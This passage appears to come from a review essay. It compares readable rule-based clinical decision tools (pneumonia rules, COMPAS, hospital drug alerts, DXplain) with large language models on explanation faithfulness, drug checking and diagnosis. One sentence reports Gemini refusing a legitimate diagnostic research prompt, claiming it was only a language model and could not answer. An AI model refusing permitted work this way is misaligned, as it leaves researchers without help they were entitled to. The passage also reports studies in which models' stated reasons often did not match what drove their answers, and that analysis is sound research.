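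Readable models become harder to understand as they grow. In the same paper, an additive model for predicting which patients would soon return to hospital was practically as accurate as boosted trees (0.7833 against 0.7835), but it had over 4,000 terms. For each of three patients, the researchers showed the six terms that added most to the patient's risk, rather than the whole model. Even the 1997 rule sets contained between 90 and 427 rules, all combined by voting.

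These rules were learned from data, which limits what the case can show about expert systems. A lung specialist would not have written a rule that asthma protects people from pneumonia. The episode therefore supports using models that people can read, but it gives no reason to think that expert-written rules are more accurate than learned ones. Readers caught the rule because they already knew it was dangerous, and they could have missed a false rule that sounded plausible. Deleting a bad rule may also not be enough. If the 2015 model's chronic lung disease term is wrong for the same reason as its asthma term, removing only the asthma term would still leave the model giving too low a risk to patients with both conditions.

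### Rudin's argument

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin defends a version of the premise that choosing rules sacrifices little accuracy. She defines a black box as a model that is either too complicated for anyone to understand or a trade secret. She proposes instead using models whose form is restricted so that people can follow them, such as learned rules.

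Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. On structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of ages and test results, she says simple and complex methods often perform about equally well. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Interpreting the results improved the predictions more, because it exposed errors in the data that the team could then fix.

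Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to judge whether someone is likely to be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information. On data from Broward County, Florida, this list of rules was about as accurate:

1. IF the person is a man aged 18 to 20, THEN predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, IF the person is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, THEN predict an arrest.
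3. Otherwise, IF the person has more than three priors, THEN predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A program found the list by minimising the error rate plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, a rule has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to be included. Short lists also make clerical mistakes less likely. If a clerk gets 1% of entries wrong, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing at least one error. As Rudin notes, experts designed COMPAS, and people could probably interpret it if the company didn't keep it secret.

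Rudin also rejects the usual compromise of keeping the black box and building a second model to explain it. An explanation that always matched the black box would make the black box unnecessary, and one that matches it 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, without the user knowing when. Even an explanation that reproduces every output can misrepresent how the black box works. COMPAS may not use race, for example, but an explanation based on race could predict its scores fairly well because age and criminal history are correlated with race. Rudin proposes forbidding black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require companies to report how well interpretable models perform.

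The pneumonia figures fit Rudin's argument, but like COMPAS, they concern one yes-or-no outcome and a table that somebody has already filled in. Rudin accepts that deep learning has large advantages with images, though she thinks parts of such models can be made interpretable. Her examples don't show that a short list of rules would be enough to choose among thousands of diseases based on a doctor's note, so the premise has to be tested separately for that task.

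### Does medicine need reasons?

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, that doctors have never insisted on knowing how a treatment works. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone could explain its effects. He thought doctors need good evidence that a treatment works, and should ask the same of a diagnostic program.

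Testing the network on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem revealed by the asthma rule. Those patients with asthma would have gone to intensive care too, so the network would have predicted their survival correctly. Drugs are judged by whether they change what happens to patients in trials, and a high AUC on old records is much weaker evidence. In a talk, Caruana (2017) described an imaginary model that had learned from a million patients and had an AUC of 0.95, and said it was still unsafe to use until an expert could understand and edit it.

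A trial could be the answer. Cooper and colleagues thought it would be unethical to randomly assign pneumonia patients to home or hospital, but in 1997 they suggested randomly choosing which clinicians would get the program. Their 2005 paper cites a controlled trial with 1,743 patients in which giving doctors a mortality model's output reduced hospital resource use without harming patients. London's argument is strong for a program that has passed such a trial. The pneumonia network had not. The team was still deciding whether to begin a trial, which would have put patients at risk from errors nobody could list.

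Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, share much of Rudin's distrust of after-the-fact explanations. They argue that current methods are unlikely to make a model's decisions about an individual patient transparent, earn clinicians' trust for good reasons or reduce bias. Yet where Rudin would replace the black box, they would keep it and test it more thoroughly. *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, published in *Science* the same year, adds a practical point. Many of the AI devices that American regulators had cleared were black boxes, so a rule requiring explanations would in practice produce after-the-fact ones. (American device law does ask, for some software, whether clinicians can review the basis of its advice.)

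The two camps disagree about whether good readable models exist for the task. If a readable model is as accurate as the black box, as with pneumonia, there is little reason to use the black box. Otherwise, the choice is between an opaque program with good trial results and a readable one that is wrong about more patients.

### Can an LLM's reasons do the same job?

An LLM can write out its reasons in ordinary English, which neither the pneumonia network nor a table of weights could do, but those reasons concern only one answer. The asthma rule covered every patient with asthma, and people could read it before the program had advised on anyone. A tester who already suspects a problem with asthma can add asthma to a hundred cases and see whether the LLM's predicted risk falls, but the rule list revealed the problem when nobody had thought to test for it.

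The reasons a language model gives may also differ from the ones it used. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) tested six mostly small models, including GPT-4o-mini and the medical model MedGemma, on 150 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Each model had to give its reasoning, the key clinical concepts behind its answer, the answer and a confidence score. The researchers then deleted one cited concept at a time from the question and asked again. If the answer changed, they counted the concept as one the model had used.

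Only 23.3% of the cited concepts passed. The share was lower for correct answers (21.2%) than for wrong ones (39.8%), and models that answered more consistently also tended to score lower. Pairs of models agreed on 81% of answers but shared only about 9% of the concepts they cited.

The deletion test is a poor measure of faithfulness, so these results are less damning than they sound. Suppose a patient has two findings that each point strongly to the same disease. Deleting one should not change the diagnosis, even if the doctor truthfully mentioned both. MYCIN could fail the test in the same way whenever two of its rules supported the same organism. Easy questions often contain several sufficient clues, which could explain why correct answers scored worse. Bolla and colleagues acknowledge that redundant clues can distort the score.

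Chance, by contrast, raises the faithfulness score. OpenBioLLM gave the same answer on only 73% of repeated runs, so some of its answers would have changed even without a deletion, and the score does not correct for this. This may partly explain why consistent models looked less faithful. In the paper's worked example, GPT-4o-mini diagnosed DiGeorge syndrome in a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect, and the researchers counted "DiGeorge syndrome" itself as a cited concept that had passed the test. But that is the model's conclusion, and it does not appear among the findings in the case as printed, so it is unclear what they deleted.

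A simpler measurement from the same study is harder to dismiss. When GPT-4o-mini answered a question ten times, it gave the same answer on 92% of runs, but the lists of key concepts from any two runs overlapped by only about 13%. Some of this difference may be in wording rather than ideas. Still, a doctor who asks twice may well get the same diagnosis for different reasons, whereas a system with fixed rules produces the same trace each time it is given the same facts. The study looked only at outputs, so it doesn't show which computations inside the models produced the answers, and none of the six models tested was among the strongest available in 2026.

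### What explanations do to doctors

An unfaithful explanation could still be useful if it helped doctors catch the model's mistakes. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this with 101 American radiologists in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 cases from a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to receive no help, a diagnosis from GPT-4 with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

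Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than the group without help (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points higher than the group with the plain diagnosis. Neither the plain diagnosis nor the list significantly improved accuracy over no help.

This is partly because some groups got better advice than others. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. When it gave a list, the first item was right in 65% of cases. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect. Radiologists given the list got 95.8% of those cases right, compared with 94.0% for those given the reasoning. The researchers point out that this check leaves out the cases where help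 mattered most. In another analysis, they adjusted for whether the advice was correct, and the results still favoured step-by-step reasoning.

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were no better at rejecting a wrong diagnosis than those who saw a plain diagnosis. They adopted it 30% of the time, compared with 25% to 31% for a plain diagnosis. The researchers believe that the reasoning helped radiologists to spot errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists adopted it 63% of the time if the accompanying explanation was correct and 80% of the time if it was not.

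The radiologists did not seem to check GPT-4's reasoning closely. When its diagnosis was right, they followed it in 90.8% of cases where the step-by-step explanation was correct and 94.0% of cases where the explanation contained errors.

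## Hospital drug alerts: how rules behave in daily use

The pneumonia team found the asthma rule before it was used on any patient. Hospitals have used readable rules in patient care for decades, in the software that doctors use to order drugs. The software compares each order with the patient's record and shows a warning if a rule matches. Most drug alerts are plain IF-THEN rules without MYCIN's certainty factors. Drug-interaction checkers look up pairs of drugs in a curated table of interactions graded by severity.

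### A rule made of codes

Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeats, can damage the thyroid. Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston therefore wanted patients taking it to have a yearly blood test for thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH). Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, describe the hospital's alert, which comes to this:

IF the patient's medication list contains drug code 40
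AND the patient has been taking that drug for at least a year
AND the record has no TSH result from the past year
THEN suggest a TSH test.

Other alerts also check the route (tablet, injection, eye drops) or compare a laboratory value with a threshold, such as the level of kidney function below which the usual dose is too high. The amiodarone rule always gives the same answer for the same codes and dates, and a doctor could check its medical content in under a minute. But it failed for a growing number of patients for more than two years before anyone noticed.

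### Four alerts that went wrong

In November 2009 the hospital's internal code for amiodarone changed from 40 to 7099, and nobody updated the rule. Patients already taking the drug kept the old code, so the alert still worked for them. New patients did not need the test until they had taken the drug for a year, so the error had no effect at first. After that, the number of alerts slowly fell as existing patients stopped taking amiodarone and new ones started. In February 2013 Wright was demonstrating the alert to other researchers when it failed to appear for several test patients. The team fixed the rule the next day.

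Wright and colleagues then plotted the daily counts of all 201 active alerts and investigated the odd patterns.

| Alert | What changed | How long the fault lasted | How people found it | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | The drug's code | November 2009 to February 2013 | It failed in a demonstration | 9,774 missing alerts |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Someone added conditions on sex and smoking but no values to match | 850 days | A graph of daily alerts, drawn after the alert had resumed | 176,708 missing alerts |
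| All reminders | A software upgrade meant to tidy the code | A few days | Users reported it immediately | 859,182 extra alerts |
| Antiplatelet drugs, such as aspirin, for heart patients | After a reboot, a separate service listed no drugs as antiplatelet | 19 days | Users reported it almost immediately | 69,592 extra alerts |

(The estimates count alerts, not patients, and one patient can trigger the same alert many times.)

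The extra alerts were easy to notice. After the upgrade, for example, the software suggested mammograms and Pap smears for a healthy two-month-old boy. The missing alerts went unnoticed for years because a doctor who sees no warning has no reason to think there should have been one.

In three of the four cases, nobody had changed the rule itself. A fixed rule is predictable only as long as its inputs keep their meaning and the software around it works as before. A doctor reading the amiodarone rule in 2011 would have found nothing wrong unless they knew that code 40 was no longer used for new prescriptions. The Stanford group's checker for ONCOCIN would not have helped, because no rules were missing or in conflict. A program like CHECK, which looks for conditions that can never be met, might have caught the fault in the lead rule.

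Because the rules were readable, the faults could be repaired. Once the team knew that the amiodarone alert was failing, it could find the outdated code and add the new one. The lead rule's history was harder to reconstruct. The engineers' change log showed no edits since 2006, and the automatic log was faulty, so the team had to restore old backup tapes to see earlier versions of the rule. Someone had removed the stray conditions in 2011, again without recording the change.

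Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors who oversee hospital software, and 27 reported at least one malfunction. Twenty-four had learned of problems from users' reports, while only nine had found any through ongoing testing. The officers volunteered, so the survey cannot show how common malfunctions are, but Brigham and Women's was clearly not the only hospital to have them.

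### Eye drops that count as pills

Many rules refer to a list of drugs, and people often build these lists from active ingredients. This causes errors when an ingredient has different uses depending on how it is given. Cyclosporine capsules prevent the rejection of transplanted organs, and patients who take them need regular blood tests. Cyclosporine eye drops treat dry eyes and barely enter the blood. Drug databases give the capsules and the drops different codes, but a rule based on the ingredient applies to both. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine faults of this kind from several organisations.

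| Purpose of the rule | What it got wrong | Result | How people found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest drugs to help smokers quit | Counted a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes as a smoking treatment | Missing alert | One of the researchers saw a Facebook advertisement for the spray |
| Suggest beta-blockers for heart patients | Counted timolol eye drops for glaucoma | Missing alert | Not reported |
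| Warn about two anticoagulants (blood thinners) | Ignored pairs given by different routes | Missing alert | Not reported |
| Suggest blood tests for cyclosporine | Counted eye drops | False alarm | Users' comments |
| Warn about heart-rhythm risks of certain antibiotics | Counted eye drops | False alarm | Users' comments |
| Prevent extra anaesthetic after a long-acting one | Counted lidocaine applied to the skin | False alarm | Users' comments |
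| Warn about duplicate steroids | Counted steroids applied to the skin | False alarm | Not reported |
| Find patients on several blood pressure drugs for a study | Counted minoxidil for hair loss | Wrong patients selected | An audit |
| Prioritise people with weak immune systems for Covid-19 vaccines | Counted steroid injections into joints | Wrong patients prioritised | Not reported |

Wright and colleagues do not report how long these faults lasted. Users' comments exposed three of the four false alarms (one doctor wrote "cyclosporine is eye drops!") but none of the missing alerts.

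The varenicline rule was correct until 2021, when the nasal spray came on the market and the drug database automatically added it to the list. The advice to smokers was still sound and only the list had changed, whereas MYCIN's rules went out of date because medicine changed. The anticoagulant fault shows why one general setting for routes does not work. Ignoring duplicates by different routes makes sense for an antifungal shampoo and an antifungal tablet, but not for two drugs that thin the blood, so someone has to decide drug by drug.

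A change in hospital practice can have the same effect even if every code is right. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) describe a Mayo Clinic alert for patients who lacked the right isolation precautions for their infection. Overrides rose sharply in April 2023, but technical staff found no error in the logic. The clinic had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks around that time.

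### Why doctors override most alerts

A doctor overrides an alert by going ahead with the order anyway. Articles often state that doctors override 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. This range comes from a 2006 review by Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry*, which covered 17 publications, nine of them with override rates. The 49% matches the lowest rate in a five-year study of alerts for definite drug allergies at a Boston teaching hospital, where the rate rose to 73%. The 96% was for medium-severity interaction alerts in Boston primary care. The review also includes results outside the range, such as one hospital where doctors overrode only 27% of alerts about serious overdoses.

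The main cause was alert fatigue. Doctors saw so many trivial, irrelevant or repeated alerts that they stopped paying attention, even to important ones. Two of the studies found that 36.5% and 39% of alerts were false. Many overrides were therefore reasonable. In one study, reviewers agreed with 95.6% of doctors' overrides of valid alerts. Patients had adverse events after 2.3% to 6% of overrides. Of the two studies that assessed preventability, one found that 0.8% of overrides had led to a preventable event, and the other found that none had.

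*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a later study, is less reassuring. It examined 496 overridden interaction alerts from 2009 to 2011, in primary care practices that had already removed many unimportant warnings. Reviewers judged 68.2% of the overrides appropriate, but some of the others put patients at risk of sharp falls in blood pressure or heart damage. The sample came from the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often, so the share of appropriate overrides may be lower than average.

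An override rate also gives little information about what the doctor did next. Simona, Lourenço and colleagues (2026) found that doctors at Geneva University Hospitals responded to warnings about a heart-rhythm risk mainly by monitoring the patient (*QT prolongation alerts lead to monitoring but rarely to therapeutic changes*). A count of changed prescriptions would not include that response.

Allergy alerts show how cautious rules produce fatigue. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, analysed all 101,492 allergy alerts shown to prescribers at an Alabama hospital in 2023. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of them, including 98.5% of those for potentially life-threatening reactions. Only 9.7% of the alerts were for the drug on the patient's allergy list. The rest were for related drugs, such as codeine for a patient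 with a recorded morphine allergy. In 52% of all alerts, the patient had already received the prescribed drug since the allergy was recorded. Masud and colleagues suggest that hospitals could safely suppress many of these alerts, but they assumed that patients who had received a drug had tolerated it, and did not check for reactions.

Hospitals can switch off rules that doctors find annoying, so the same product can behave very differently in two places. Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed*, tested the commercial rule base Medi-Span with invented patients and dangerous orders. With every alert switched on, it caught 94% of the orders. Hospitals using it in 2018 caught 65.7% on average, with scores from 24.2% to 100%. The brand of patient-record software explained only about 0.1% of the variation, so the researchers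 point to hospitals' own settings. Two of the researchers work for Medi-Span's maker, and the score measures how many dangerous orders are caught but not how many needless alerts doctors would face. Still, a hospital that buys a verified set of rules cannot assume that its own version will perform as well.

### Do alerts prevent harm?

*Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a rule-based system at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai. In 2024 the system checked about 2.6 million prescriptions and flagged 123,914 at three levels.

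| Level | What the doctor had to do | Flagged | Stopped | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 517 | 1.0% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason | 68,341 | 37,039 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 3,321 | 96.9% |

The mandatory figure is high largely because the software would not issue those prescriptions unless the doctor revised them. Doctors could usually get past a warning by typing a reason. Of the 25,844 flagged prescriptions with a written reason, the system stopped only 3.1%. If a pharmacist was online to review the reason but did not respond within 30 seconds, the prescription went through.

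A prescription counts as "irrational" here if it breaks a rule, so stopping one does not necessarily prevent harm. On 15 April pharmacists revised the dose rule for mometasone, a children's nasal spray. The system had been flagging two to four of these prescriptions a month, and in May it flagged 3,022. Doctors are very unlikely to have changed how they prescribed the spray that much so suddenly. The episode shows that readable rules are easy to change and that a hospital's error count depends heavily on the rules it uses.

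Evidence from other hospitals is mostly favourable but weak. Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, reviewed 69 studies, 58 of which found that alerts improved prescribing. Eight of the 13 randomised trials found an improvement, as did 50 of the 56 other studies, most of which did not account for seasonal changes. Only 11 studies measured what happened to patients, and seven of those found a benefit, such as fewer falls or less kidney damage.

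Forcing doctors to comply with alerts also has risks. One trial in the review tested an alert that made it very hard to prescribe the blood thinner warfarin together with a particular antibiotic. Some patients who needed the antibiotic got it late, others stopped warfarin by mistake, and the researchers ended the trial early.

Showing fewer alerts may work better. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* describes a trial with 9,887 intensive-care patients in which doctors saw only the interaction alerts that mattered most in intensive care. Patients received 12% to 14% fewer high-risk drug combinations and spent less time in intensive care.

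### Language models as drug checkers

An LLM could in principle read the whole record and recognise that a patient's cyclosporine is in eye drops. But in the most direct comparison with a curated checker, the LLM produced far more alerts. In September 2025, Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues gave ChatGPT-5 the drug lists of 101 intensive-care patients and asked it to report only major or contraindicated interactions (*Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, 2026). They set the temperature to 0 to limit variation between runs and compared the answers with those from UpToDate's interaction checker.

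ChatGPT-5 raised 726 alerts, about seven per patient, while UpToDate found about one per patient. Only 80 of these alerts were for drug pairs that UpToDate put in its two most serious categories, and 349 were for pairs with no interaction listed in UpToDate. ChatGPT-5 flagged 59 interactions that UpToDate rated major and missed 25 others. UpToDate can be wrong or incomplete, so some of the extra alerts may have been valid, but showing doctors all of them would probably worsen alert fatigue.

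The study's headline figures, a sensitivity of 69.8% and a specificity of 52.4%, are less useful because they measure whether the two systems agreed on "major" or "contraindicated" ratings, not whether ChatGPT-5 detected an interaction. The researchers also seem to have divided by ChatGPT-5's totals instead of UpToDate's. With UpToDate as the reference, the same table gives a sensitivity of 81.5% and a specificity of 36.7%.

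In *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested a broader task, checking a full set of notes for prescribing errors. They put 91 errors into 40 invented cases. In a validation test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, found 51% of the errors, and only 35% of the problems it reported were real. Pharmacists found 46% on their own and 61% with the model's help, but the differences between the model, the pharmacists and the two together were not statistically significant. Pharmacists found fewer wrong doses with help (43%) than without it (52%). The study did not test a rule-based system, so it cannot show whether one would have helped more.

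*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) tested an LLM system on the real records of 277 patients in north-west England. The system recognised every patient who had a problem and raised a false alarm for about 17% of those who had none. However, it identified all the problems and the right responses for only 46.9% of patients. It failed more often because it was overconfident, applied a standard guideline without adjusting it to the patient, or misunderstood how care works in practice than because it lacked drug knowledge. Doctors make similar complaints about fixed rules, but engineers cannot correct an LLM's errors by adding a code to a list. They have to change the model or its instructions and then test it again on many patients.

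Clinicians don't always follow an LLM's alerts either. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial that randomly assigned groups of clinicians or clinics to work with or without an LLM. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the LLM's most urgent alerts and judged 91.8% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of the reviewed cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The trial found no evidence that the LLM changed how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly (odds ratio 0.86, 95% confidence interval 0.48 to 1.55), but the interval is wide enough to include a substantial benefit or harm.

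## DXplain, ChatGPT and Gemini on the same patient cases

A diagnostic program has to choose among thousands of diseases, a much broader task than checking a single drug order. The most direct evidence of how much accuracy people give up by using a curated system for diagnosis comes from the laboratory that makes DXplain, which tested its own program, ChatGPT and Gemini on the same patient cases. DXplain is not strictly rule-based, so the study compares curated medical knowledge with LLMs and provides little evidence about IF-THEN rules.

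### How DXplain ranks diseases

In 2024 DXplain's knowledge base held more than 2,680 disease profiles, over 6,100 findings and hundreds of thousands of data points connecting diseases to findings. Each connection has a rating for frequency and another for evoking strength, and these can differ widely. Most people with malaria have a fever, but a fever is weak evidence of malaria because hundreds of other conditions also cause it. Malaria parasites in a blood sample are very strong evidence of the disease.

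The doctor searches DXplain's dictionary for each finding and enters it as present or absent. The program compares the findings with its profile of each disease, counts some for the disease and others against it, accounts for how common the disease is, and produces a ranked list of diseases. The doctor enters laboratory results as words such as "high" or "normal", so the program never uses the measured number.

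### Thirty-six unpublished cases

Feldman and colleagues used 36 cases that three academic medical centres had prepared from real patients for a 1999 trial of diagnostic programs. The cases are hard, and the final diagnoses rest on definitive tests, follow-up or autopsy. The case writers removed details that would have given the answer away. DXplain's developers had owned copies for over 20 years but report that they never used them to build or adjust the program. They also found no published copies, so the cases are unlikely to have been in the LLMs' training data.

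ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 received the text of each case as written, in March 2024. DXplain cannot read prose, so its cases needed preparation:

1. Six doctors who had not worked on DXplain marked the findings in the text. Three of them read each case. They marked every finding they saw, and separately the ones they thought relevant to the diagnosis.
2. Two of DXplain's developers, who did not know the diagnoses, kept the findings that at least two of the three doctors had marked.
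3. The same two developers matched each finding to a term in DXplain's vocabulary. They treated laboratory values within 5% of the limits of the normal range as normal.

In a sample of the cases, all three doctors marked 91% of the findings that at least one of them marked. They agreed much less about which findings were relevant. Of the findings that at least one doctor thought relevant, only 20% were chosen by all three, and half were chosen by just one.

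The researchers asked each LLM to act as the discussant at a hospital conference and list at least 25 diagnoses in order of likelihood. Halfway through, Gemini returned a message that it was only a language model and could not answer, so they reworded the request. They then checked whether the correct diagnosis, or an accepted synonym, appeared among the first 25.

| System and input | In the top 25, without laboratory results | In the top 5, without laboratory results | In the top 25, with laboratory results | In the top 5, with laboratory results |
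|---|---|---|---|---|
| DXplain, all findings | 20 | 10 | 26 | 14 |
| DXplain, relevant findings only | 18 | 10 | 23 | 14 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 15 | 7 | 23 | 13 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 14 | 10 | 21 | 8 |

DXplain with all findings came first or tied for first in every column, but none of its differences from the LLMs was statistically significant. The difference closest to significance was its lead over Gemini without laboratory results (20 cases to 14, P = 0.08). Laboratory results made a bigger difference than the choice of system, adding six cases to DXplain's total, eight to ChatGPT's and seven to Gemini's.

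The hospital group headlined its press release *Traditional Diagnostic Decision Support Systems Outperform Generative AI for Diagnosing Disease*, but acknowledged in the text that the results were not statistically significant. Doctors who use DXplain today enter the findings they consider relevant. With findings chosen this way and laboratory results included, DXplain found 23 diagnoses, the same number as ChatGPT.

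### Which cases each system found

Totals hide whether two systems fail on the same patients. Feldman and colleagues also counted a case as found if the diagnosis appeared with any version of the input, which gave DXplain 27 cases, ChatGPT 24 and Gemini 22. DXplain and ChatGPT overlapped like this:

| | ChatGPT found it | ChatGPT missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DXplain found it | 20 | 7 | 27 |
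| DXplain missed it | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Total | 24 | 12 | 36 |

Only the 11 cases in which one system found the diagnosis and the other missed it can show which is better. If the systems were equally good, each of those cases would be like a coin toss. The chance of four or fewer heads in 11 tosses is 562/2,048, or 27%, and doubling it to allow for a lead in either direction gives a P value of about 0.55. Two equally good systems would therefore split seven to four, or more unevenly, fairly often. The same calculation for DXplain and Gemini, which split nine to four, gives a P value of about 0.27.

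The sample was too small to reliably detect a difference between DXplain and ChatGPT. If DXplain's true advantage were as large as in this sample, a study would need roughly 340 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Counting a case as a success if any version of the input succeeded also helps DXplain slightly, because it had four attempts at each case and the LLMs had two.

DXplain and ChatGPT together found 31 of the 36 diagnoses, and adding Gemini brought the total to 33. Feldman and colleagues see promise in combining the systems. But two lists can contain 50 different diagnoses and three can contain 75, so some of the gain must come from naming more diseases. It would be fairer to compare the combined list from two systems with 50 diagnoses from one. Trials with doctors would also be needed to show whether they notice the right diagnosis in such a list.

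### Why DXplain missed nine diagnoses

DXplain had a profile for the correct disease in all 36 cases, so none of its nine misses was due to a missing profile. The study therefore did not test how much missing profiles reduce a curated system's accuracy.

In several of the nine cases, the patient had a rare disease with vague findings such as fever, chills and anaemia. With findings this vague, DXplain ranks common diseases first. As an invented example, suppose disease A is 100 times as common as disease B, and a patient has four findings that each occur 1.5 times as often in B. If the findings are independent, they favour B by a factor of 1.5⁴, or about 5, which still leaves A about 20 times as likely. DXplain's weights are not true probabilities, but they have the same effect. Ranking A first is therefore right for most patients with those findings, though not for those who have B. Some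 versions of DXplain help by listing the top rare diseases separately.

One patient had a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain) with none of the classic signs. The illness had lasted two weeks, which is unusually long, and the notes recorded that a head CT scan showed no such bleeding. A low ranking for this diagnosis is understandable when the scan that should reveal it was negative.

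At least two misses came from errors in the knowledge base. The profile of cryoglobulinemia lacked a finding, and the profile of aortic dissection penalized a long history of symptoms too heavily. Tracing helps most with these misses, because a developer can add the finding or change the weight, and the correction applies to every later patient. The new weight still needs testing, because making it too lenient would raise dissection on the lists of people who have had harmless chest pain for weeks. Tracing helps much less with rare diseases that have vague findings. The developers know why DXplain ranks these diseases low, but moving them all up would push common diseases down the lists of the larger number of patients who have common diseases.

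Feldman and colleagues don't similarly explain the 12 diagnoses ChatGPT missed or the 14 Gemini missed. They do suggest finding more errors in DXplain by asking an LLM to justify correct diagnoses that DXplain left out. This seems a sensible use of an LLM's explanations, because they don't need to reflect how the LLM actually produced its answer. If the LLM lists a finding as occurring in cryoglobulinemia, an editor can check that in the medical literature.

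### How much depended on preparation

DXplain's score came from careful work that its ordinary users would not repeat. Three doctors read each case, and two people who know the program's vocabulary better than almost any customer matched the findings to its terms. A busy doctor working alone would probably enter fewer findings and match some of them to the wrong term. Someone only had to paste the case text into the LLMs, although a doctor had written that text as a tidy summary.

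DXplain did best when it was given every finding and every laboratory result, but doctors are unlikely to type all of them in. Feldman and colleagues therefore want software to extract the findings from the patient's record. That could remove most of the labour, but the software would have to be about as reliable as the three doctors who extracted the findings.

ChatGPT's score may have depended just as much on how the researchers used it. In an earlier test that Feldman and colleagues cite, G. W. Rutledge gave GPT-4 the same 36 cases, and it listed the correct diagnosis among its first six in 22 of them (61%). In Feldman's test, ChatGPT listed it among the first five in only 13. Feldman and colleagues say that Rutledge's result agrees well with their own 64%, but their figure counts correct diagnoses anywhere in a list of 25. One extra place on the list probably doesn't explain nine more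 correct cases. Differences in the prompt, the model version or ordinary variation between runs might explain them, and any of these could affect ChatGPT's score by more than the gap between ChatGPT and DXplain.

Isabel Pro, the commercial system that matches a doctor's words to medical documents, also did slightly better than ChatGPT-4. *Comparative Study to Evaluate the Accuracy of Differential Diagnosis Lists*, a study of Google's models, cites a comparison on 201 cases in which Isabel Pro found 175 diagnoses and ChatGPT-4 found 165. This lead of five percentage points could also be due to chance, depending on how many cases both systems missed.

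In early 2024, good curated systems did at least as well as the best-known LLMs on hard cases. DXplain changes slowly, one profile at a time, while the LLMs it was compared with are now several generations old. Feldman and colleagues expected their findings to change for that reason.

### A newer model on journal cases

Six months after Feldman's test of ChatGPT, OpenAI released the first of its o1 models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) tested the series on several sets of cases in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, published in *Science*. The largest set was 143 clinicopathological conferences from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which are difficult cases that hospital doctors discuss and the journal then publishes. Researchers have tried diagnostic programs on these conferences since the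 1950s.

The early version, o1-preview, listed the correct diagnosis in 78.3% of the cases and ranked it first in 52%. Two doctors scored the lists. The model also chose the next test in 136 cases, and the doctors judged its choice correct in 87.5% of them and unhelpful in 1.5%.

In the preprint *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), Brodeur and colleagues compare this result with published figures for older diagnosis generators and LLMs going back to 2012, and conclude that LLMs have overtaken the older programs. This comparison is weaker evidence than a head-to-head test because, as they note, the systems were not all tested on the same cases. For example, Isabel Pro's 87% on its 201 cases is higher than o1-preview's 78%, but this doesn't show that Isabel Pro is better.

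GPT-4 was roughly level with DXplain on Feldman's cases. On 70 of the conferences that both GPT-4 and o1-preview attempted, o1-preview's list contained the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 88.6% of cases, compared with 72.9% for GPT-4. If that gain carried over to Feldman's cases, o1-preview would probably outperform DXplain on them. This is an inference across different patients and scoring methods, and Brodeur and colleagues did not run DXplain.

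### Cases that nobody could have memorised

Published cases and their answers may have been in a model's training data. o1-preview's accuracy was 79.8% on conference cases from before its training cutoff and 73.5% on later ones. The difference was not significant (P = 0.59), but only 34 of the 143 cases came after the cutoff, so the comparison could have missed a moderate effect.

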